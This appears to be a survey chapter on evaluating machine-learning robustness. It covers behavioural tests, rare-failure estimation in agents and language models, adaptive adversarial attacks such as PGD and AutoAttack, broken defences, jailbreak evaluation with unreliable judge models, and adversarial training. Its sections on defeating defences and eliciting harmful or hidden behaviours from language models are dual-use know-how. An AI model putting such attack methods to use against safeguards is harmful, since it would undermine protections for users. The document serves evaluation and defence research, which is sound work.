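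- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make it more positive, but the classifier failed this test 34.6% of the time.

Only the first form needs labels, and the template supplies them. A tester who fills one template with ten negations, ten verbs and twenty things gets 2,000 labelled sentences.

These percentages are shares of generated sentences, which customers may seldom write, so they do not estimate the failure rate in use. They do point the developer to a specific fault to repair, which an overall accuracy score does not. In a small experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

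### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because its code is a fixed series of arithmetic steps and nearly any input runs all of them.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead, the small units inside a network that each output a number. A test set's neuron coverage is

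(number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) / (number of neurons).

If one image activates 200 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a second image activates 100 others, the coverage is 30%. The program DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise coverage and expose errors. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until one network classifies it differently from the others and a previously inactive neuron switches on. At least one network must be wrong when their answers differ, so the program doesn't need labelled images. It found thousands of errors in networks for tasks including driving and malware detection.

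That result doesn't show whether coverage helped, because the program also searched for disagreements directly. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of coverage separately in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term rewarding higher coverage to existing attack algorithms and compared the resulting test sets. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, their images looked less natural, and the errors were concentrated in fewer classes.

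The problem is probably the analogy with software. A bug in a line of code has no effect until that line runs, so tests must at least run the line to find the bug. A network's error usually comes from how strongly many neurons respond together. A set of test images can activate each of those neurons at least once without any image producing the harmful combination. High neuron coverage is therefore a weak reason to stop testing.

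### Searching for rare failures and weighting them

The rarer a failure is, the longer random testing takes to find it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents, which are programs that choose a sequence of actions, in two simulations. One agent drove a car round a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even if testers ran 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's training had used, they would have a chance of over 5% of seeing no falls.

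Earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, fail much more often than the final one, and often in similar situations. The researchers therefore trained a network on records of these earlier versions to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the posture of the body. They then tested the final agent mostly on starting conditions with a high predicted probability of failure.

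Concentrating on dangerous starts inflates the number of failures, so a tester who wants the true rate has to correct for it. The standard correction is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum, over all failures, of P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose dangerous starts make up 1% of ordinary use, and the tester uses them in 50% of 1,000 tests. Each failure on a dangerous start gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If there are four such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is 4 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 12,500. A thousand ordinary tests would most likely have found no failures. Better predictions make the estimate less noisy, but it is correct on average even with poor ones, provided the test can still pick any start from which the agent might fail.

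The table shows a large reduction in the number of episodes needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
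| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing helps less with estimating a failure rate than with finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. If the final agent fails in a way that its earlier versions never did, the predictor will rate the starting conditions that lead to that failure as safe, and the tests will rarely include them. With a limited number of tests, the estimate will then usually be too low. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests.

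### Outputs too rare to sample

A language model is also a classifier in that, at each step, it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random inputs, when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

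The researchers compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target token more likely. The second, which they call activation extrapolation, works without finding any such input. In its main version, they record the model's internal state just before the output for *n* random inputs and split each state into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. They treat the two parts as independent and combine every first part with every second part, which gives *n*² artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the target. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations.

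Both approaches beat random sampling in these experiments, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the other approach. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse, no search will find an input that gives a particular code. Yet the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the output as random. Similarly, a dangerous behaviour might have a trigger too well hidden for a search to find, even though the behaviour's probability can be estimated.

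Importance sampling also looks less convincing on closer inspection. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which charges 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. This score is undefined when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a developer would not have those probabilities. They repeated the tests with a score that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returned zero, the most dangerous mistake in a safety test. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but guessed too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

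Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves towards the rare event in stages through the model's internal states, was less biased but more erratic from token to token. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while the older extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted much more. These results don't have much bearing yet on deployed systems, because the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, the behaviour was the output of a single token, and nobody has shown that the results hold for models with more than four layers.

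Studies of larger models usually fix the request and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it chose tokens at random in the usual way, with 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers estimated such probabilities by sampling from a less safe version of the model and applying the importance-sampling correction. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But ordinary rewording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict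 the probability for another. The method also needs access to the model's parameters and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a failure remains after a developer has trained a model to avoid it. They find how that training changed the model, then reverse the change, continuing past the original model until the failure is common. In their main example, a program that should compare two passwords safely, one model altered this way failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. They use the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with the amount of reversal, then extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method assumes a straight line and fails if the rate does not follow it.

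*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model rather than an altered one, and keeps shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that all methods that work by making failures common provoke many of them during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe and the agent can act on the world.

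### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer who has tested only a thousand requests may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even queries that seem harmless in a single test often have a small chance of producing it. Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

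They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one query in *n* has a score above ψ, then

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger *n*.

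Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line holds, it shrinks by a third of its current size with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

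Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from Anthropic's Claude family. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

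Because a forecast is fitted to only ten points, it can change noticeably with the choice of evaluation queries. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, while a popular chatbot receives billions of queries. Forecasting for real use would therefore mean extending the line well beyond the tested range. The forecast also requires the evaluation queries to come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

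## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence

An attacker searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong rather than drawing inputs at random, so a developer who wants to know how well the classifier would withstand an attack has to make the same search. If the search fails, there may be no errors to find, or the attack algorithm may be too weak to find them. Researchers who published defences for image classifiers repeatedly concluded that there were no errors when their attacks were too weak. The best safeguard researchers have found against this mistake is the adaptive attack, which testers design with knowledge of the defence they are testing.

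### Projected gradient descent

Most such attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to test networks and to train them. PGD requires a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the image's true class. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. The gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. With an L-infinity limit of ε, the search goes as follows.

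1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range of valid brightness. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from another random point.

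Steps 2 to 4 make up the update formula, where x(t) is the image after t rounds:

x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + α × sign(g)].

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 3. The random start puts it at 102, and the gradient stays positive. The value goes to 105, then 108, then 111, which the projection pulls back to 108. The attack updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this way at once. The single-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy is the special case that takes one step of size ε from the original image.

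This climb may not end at the worst image in the set, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. They conceded that a few isolated, much higher peaks could exist. A bigger weakness is that their evidence came from networks with informative gradients, which many later defences lacked.

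### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves the classifier's errors in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, so the classifier looks robust.

Masking can come simply from the scale of a network's outputs. A network gives each class a score, picks the class with the highest one, and converts the scores into probabilities. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answers, but it brings the first class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then practically zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

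Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack greatly overestimated the robustness of a published CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered that only to 79.67%. Other attacks, under the same limit on changes to the image, lowered it to about 40%. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate much more accurate.

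Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the defences whose design causes masking by what happens to the gradient, and gave a remedy for each:

- The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Testers run the real step when they compute the network's output, and replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.
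- The defence adds randomness, so a single gradient describes only one random version of the network. Testers average the gradient over many draws.
- The defence passes the input through a long chain of repeated computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Testers rewrite the problem in other variables so that they can skip the chain.

They also listed five signs that an attack is broken: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one; an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it; random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses; a much larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful; and the attack still fails on some images when there is no limit at all. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, since they could replace the image with a picture of something else.

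The absence of the five signs proves much less, because they do not cover every case of gradient masking. A defence can show none of them and still score well only because the attack followed a bad gradient. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs were incomplete. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that other researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

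### The record of failed defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that an attacker who adapted to them could evade all ten, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). At the time, almost nobody was testing defences against adaptive attacks.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy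 on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, close to what its designers had claimed. The other kept 15% at about half that limit.

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive evaluation. To test whether these evaluations were adequate, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 defences from recent conferences that covered a wide range of ideas, and they got past all of them. Under attack, most of the defences were no more accurate than an undefended baseline.

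The new attacks needed no new technique and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Often the defenders had tested their defence with an unchanged attack that had beaten an earlier one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor measure of whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have missed the errors. Some defenders combined their method with adversarial training and claimed the benefits of both, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training cannot find the errors, the network doesn't learn to avoid them.

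Neither the nine defences nor the 13 were a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often defences fail in general. But they came from peer-reviewed papers at the field's main conferences, and in 2020 every team but one, which never replied, accepted that the attacks on its defence worked. It seems reasonable to presume that a new defence is weaker than its authors report until somebody else has tried to break it.

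### AutoAttack

Part of the problem is that defenders choose the settings of the attacks they run on their own defences. PGD's results depend heavily on its step size, and a poor choice makes the defence look good. Croce and Hein noticed that even authors who tried to follow published guidelines got this wrong. They wanted a test that would run the same way on every model, with nothing to tune, at a moderate cost. Their suite, AutoAttack, has four components with fixed settings:

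- The first is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the limit ε and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then restarts from the best image so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss, described below, and tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
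- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

In its basic form, the loss in the second component is

−(score of the true class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct class has the 5, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 still gives −0.5, so scaling up the outputs no longer hides the classifier's weaknesses. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong.

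AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. Against one defence, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48%, and the second reduced it to 0%. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, the FAB attack did not lower accuracy, but Square Attack cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, often by more than ten percentage points, and one handwritten-digit model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the 49th, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each. That takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

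### RobustBench and the "best known" figure

The weakness of a fixed suite of attacks is that it does not adapt to the defence. Croce and Hein recommended their suite as a minimum test for every new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible. At about the same time, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences they studied.

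RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses both approaches. Its main CIFAR-10 table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in most cases at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. A further column gives the "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if some other evaluation has found more errors. The ranking follows this last column. These are four of the 99 entries in the copy of April 2026:

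| Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-placed model (adversarial training) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, best entry | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network to thin out its internal features. Its best entry seems to have started from the model ranked first in the table. Under AutoAttack, the operation appeared to raise robust accuracy by 1.57 points, which would have put MeanSparse at the top. Somebody then reran two of AutoAttack's components, replacing the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had described in 2018. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the model without the operation. A second MeanSparse entry,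 built on a different network, fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the network it apparently started from.

The two-point difference is small compared with the collapses of 2018, but it turned an apparent improvement into a slight loss. RobustBench's column for potentially unreliable AutoAttack figures flags the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all, but not MeanSparse. For most entries the two accuracy columns are identical, which may mean that the AutoAttack figure is right or that nobody has built a better attack.

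The k-winners-take-all defence shows how much measured robust accuracy can depend on the attack. The defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which its designers intended to disrupt the gradient. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack combined with another run of PGD lowered it to 7.40%. RobustBench notes that an adaptive evaluation of a different network with the same defence found a robust accuracy of 0.16%.

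Building an attack for each defence takes expert time, which is why so few defences get a serious independent test. Researchers have created AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can attack published image defences on their own. If agents become good at this, developers could use them to run an adaptive evaluation before publishing a defence, but attackers could use them too.

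### A unit test for evaluations

Beating a defence shows that its evaluation was too weak, but it would be useful to find that out without beating it. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They test an attack by running it on a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example, much as a programmer's unit test runs a piece of code on a case with a known answer.

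To plant known errors in a defended network, the tester takes an image and makes two groups of random variations on it, one well inside the perturbation set and the other on its outer edge. The tester replaces only the network's last layer and trains the new one to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every image in the outer group is a permitted variation that flips the classifier's answer. The tester then runs the original attack on this altered network and repeats the process for many images. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an error, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many tries. If that does nearly as well, the planted errors are too easy to find and the test has little value.

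The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defences, all 13 of which later proved much weaker than claimed. Nobody had yet broken two of the 13, and the test pointed to the faults in their evaluations. In the first, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test because a bug let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. In the second, the original attack had ignored the detector meant to catch adversarial examples. An attack that took the detector into account cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

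Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the planted errors were so easy to find that random search found more than three-quarters of them. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the classifier's own answer instead of away from the true class, so it sometimes corrected the answer on images the classifier had already got wrong. The test cannot detect this mistake because the altered network never starts with a wrong answer.

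Passing the test is therefore necessary for an evaluation to be trusted, but not sufficient. An evaluation that fails gives no evidence that the defence is strong, though the defence may still be strong. Four of the improved attacks that broke their defences also failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. The method also needs adjusting for each unusual design, because it assumes that the network ends in a simple linear layer.

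### Language models and unreliable judges

The same thing has happened with language models. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that 12 recent defences failed against adaptive testing, though most had been reported as nearly unbreakable.

An image classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but somebody has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it is harmful. Evaluators have far too many answers to read, so they usually use another language model, known as a judge, to decide.

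Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked such judges against human readers. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and collected outputs that one automated judge had marked as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these outputs and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced sample of 2,746 outputs, where guessing would be right half the time, four other judges did, on average, only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an output harmful barely helped. Combining judges didn't help much either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

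These results come from hard cases, because people labelled only outputs that the first judge had already flagged. That leaves out plain refusals, which judges presumably handle well. It also leaves out any harmful answers that the first judge missed, so the study shows how judges overstate an attack's success but gives little evidence of how often they miss a successful attack. Still, flagged outputs are the ones that evaluators count as successes.

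The judge's errors also inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. An attack that samples thousands of answers per request gives the judge thousands of chances to flag one wrongly. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate by the judge's count. Its rate was the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

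They recommend that evaluators collect several flagged answers per request and not stop at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flagged answer means a 22% chance of a real success, while ten give

1 − 0.78^10 ≈ 92%.

Errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the true gain is smaller. Schwinn and colleagues also selected the 41 requests that judges handle most reliably, but this raised average accuracy to only 70%, and the selection removes the subtler kinds of harm from the test.

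### Counting what an attack costs

An attack's success rate also depends on how hard the tester tried. For image attacks, the number of steps is a poor measure of effort, since Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few steps. For language models, evaluators usually fix the number of queries, but one query can take far more computation than another.

Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4.2 trillion for 300 tokens. They add up the operations for everything the attack uses, including any helper model and the judge, and plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations so far. One summary figure is the number of operations at which that share reaches 50%.

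Researchers compared three automated attacks with a budget of up to ten queries. Against a model with no safety training, all three succeeded on every request, so success rate, the usual measure, could not distinguish them. Reaching a 50% success rate took 59.3 trillion operations with the most computationally demanding attack and 9.2 trillion with the least demanding. Increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters within one family multiplied the computation needed by 20 for the most demanding attack but only by 2.8 for the least demanding. Attackers can choose the least demanding attack, so a developer who reported only the most demanding one would greatly overstate the protection.

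Extra safety training had mixed effects on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack that needed the least computation now needed slightly more, 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion. But the attack that needed the most computation, which had never reached a 50% success rate against the original model, now did so at 189 trillion operations.

None of these compute requirements would deter a determined attacker. A full run of the most compute-intensive method on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. An attacker would probably need even less computation than these figures suggest, because none of the three attacks adapted to a defence. The figures also leave out the human skill needed to design an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also relied on an automated judge, so their curves may be affected by the errors that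 Schwinn and colleagues measured. The method is more useful for comparing models and attacks than for measuring how secure any one model is.

### What a credible evaluation must report

The failures above suggest what readers should look for before they believe a robustness figure.

- **The claim.** The evaluators state the exact threat model and give accuracy on unaltered inputs next to robust accuracy.
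- **The attacks.** They run a standard suite such as AutoAttack where one exists, then an attack built for this defence that targets all of its parts. They describe the attempts that failed as well as the one that worked best.
- **Evidence that the attacks work.** The attack finds planted errors, succeeds on everything when the limit is removed, and gains nothing from more steps or restarts.
- **The comparison.** They run equally strong attacks on the same model without the defence. MeanSparse looked like an improvement until somebody did this.
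- **The effort.** They give the number of steps, restarts and queries, and preferably the total computation, with results at several budgets.
- **The judge.** If a model decides what counts as a success, people check a sample of its verdicts on outputs from each attack and each model in the study, including outputs it passed as harmless.
- **The means to check.** They release the code and, where it is safe to do so, the model. Tramèr and colleagues could examine their 13 defences closely because the authors of every one had published the code or supplied it on request.

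## Training a classifier on worst-case inputs

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to build the network that held up best in the 2018 re-evaluation. The method is still the basis of every competitive model on RobustBench, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026).

### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a small average loss on the worst permitted version of each training image, instead of on the image itself. Let x be an image, y its class, δ a change from the set S of permitted changes, f the network with parameters θ, and L the loss. The problem, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) state it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, is then

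min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's.

For a linear classifier, the maximum can be computed exactly. The worst change lowers the score for the right class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with that penalty subtracted from every score. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.02 brighter in cats than the midpoint between cats and dogs. An attacker who may change it by 0.03 can more than cancel that difference, so training tends to push the pixel's weight towards zero, while a pixel that differs by 0.2 stays useful.

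### One training step

Nobody can solve either half exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between rough solutions to both. With the settings Bartoldson and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training images.
2. Keep the network's parameters fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image, with a limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
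3. Keep the altered images fixed, compute how the loss on them depends on each parameter, and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

A pixel value can cross its permitted range in eight steps, so ten are enough. Changes that fooled the classifier with its old parameters may no longer fool it with the new ones, so the next batch needs a new search, and the developer can't prepare the altered images in advance.

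### The TRADES loss

Most recent work replaces the plain loss in this procedure with TRADES, which dates from 2019 and treats accuracy and stability as separate goals:

loss = cross-entropy on the original image + β × divergence between the network's answers to the original and altered images.

The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any shift in the probabilities when the image changes, whether or not the original answer was right. The inner search looks for the change that makes this shift largest. The weight β sets how much the second term counts.

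Suppose a network gives the correct class of two a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

Raising β from 1 to 5 increases the loss from 0.33 to 1.24 and the divergence's share of it from about two-thirds to nearly all.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) compares the plain adversarial training loss with the TRADES loss on the same network. The plain loss gave 86.06% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 46.26% under AutoAttack. TRADES gave 84.33% and 51.75%, which is 1.7 points lower on unaltered images and 5.5 points higher under attack.

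Raising β does not always increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with β values from 2 to 6. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, as expected, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and fell to 70.69% at 6. Earlier researchers had found that 5 worked best for a different type of network, so developers have to tune β for each design.

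### What it costs

Bartoldson and colleagues measure the cost of a training step in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of the network on a batch. An ordinary step costs about three, one to compute the answers and the equivalent of two to work out how the loss depends on the parameters. An adversarial step with TRADES costs about 27:

- 20 for the ten attack steps, each of which runs forwards through the network and then back to the pixels
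- 1 for the network's answers to the original images
- 6 for the final loss and the update, which involve two versions of every image.

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. The best results also need long runs. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, four H100 graphics processors took about two minutes per epoch (usually 50,000 images in this work). A run of 2,000 epochs would take nearly three days at that speed.

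Training with a single attack step would avoid most of the extra computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the options on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, an established single-step method gave a robust accuracy of 22.68%, compared with 23.78% for ten steps. At 32/255, the same single-step method fell to 0%, while ten steps gave 4.13% and an improved single-step method gave 3.46%.

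### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows how robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen, using data from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers after the name give their depth and relative width. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

| Training | Network | Additional images | Unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
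| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 (limit of 7.9/255) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
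| Adversarial, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Additional data seems to have improved robust accuracy more than larger networks did. The two 2020 entries come from the same paper and use the same network, and the additional real images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points. Without those images, network size hardly mattered in that paper, since WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82% and the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 only 57.14%. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added three points when the additional images were used.

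Adversarial training needs so much data partly because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall during training even though the training loss keeps improving and ordinary accuracy stays steady. More varied images delay this. Since 2021, developers have mostly got them from generative models. The best results have come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by removing the noise gradually. RobustBench doesn't count these images as extra data. The leading recipe trains the diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images alone.

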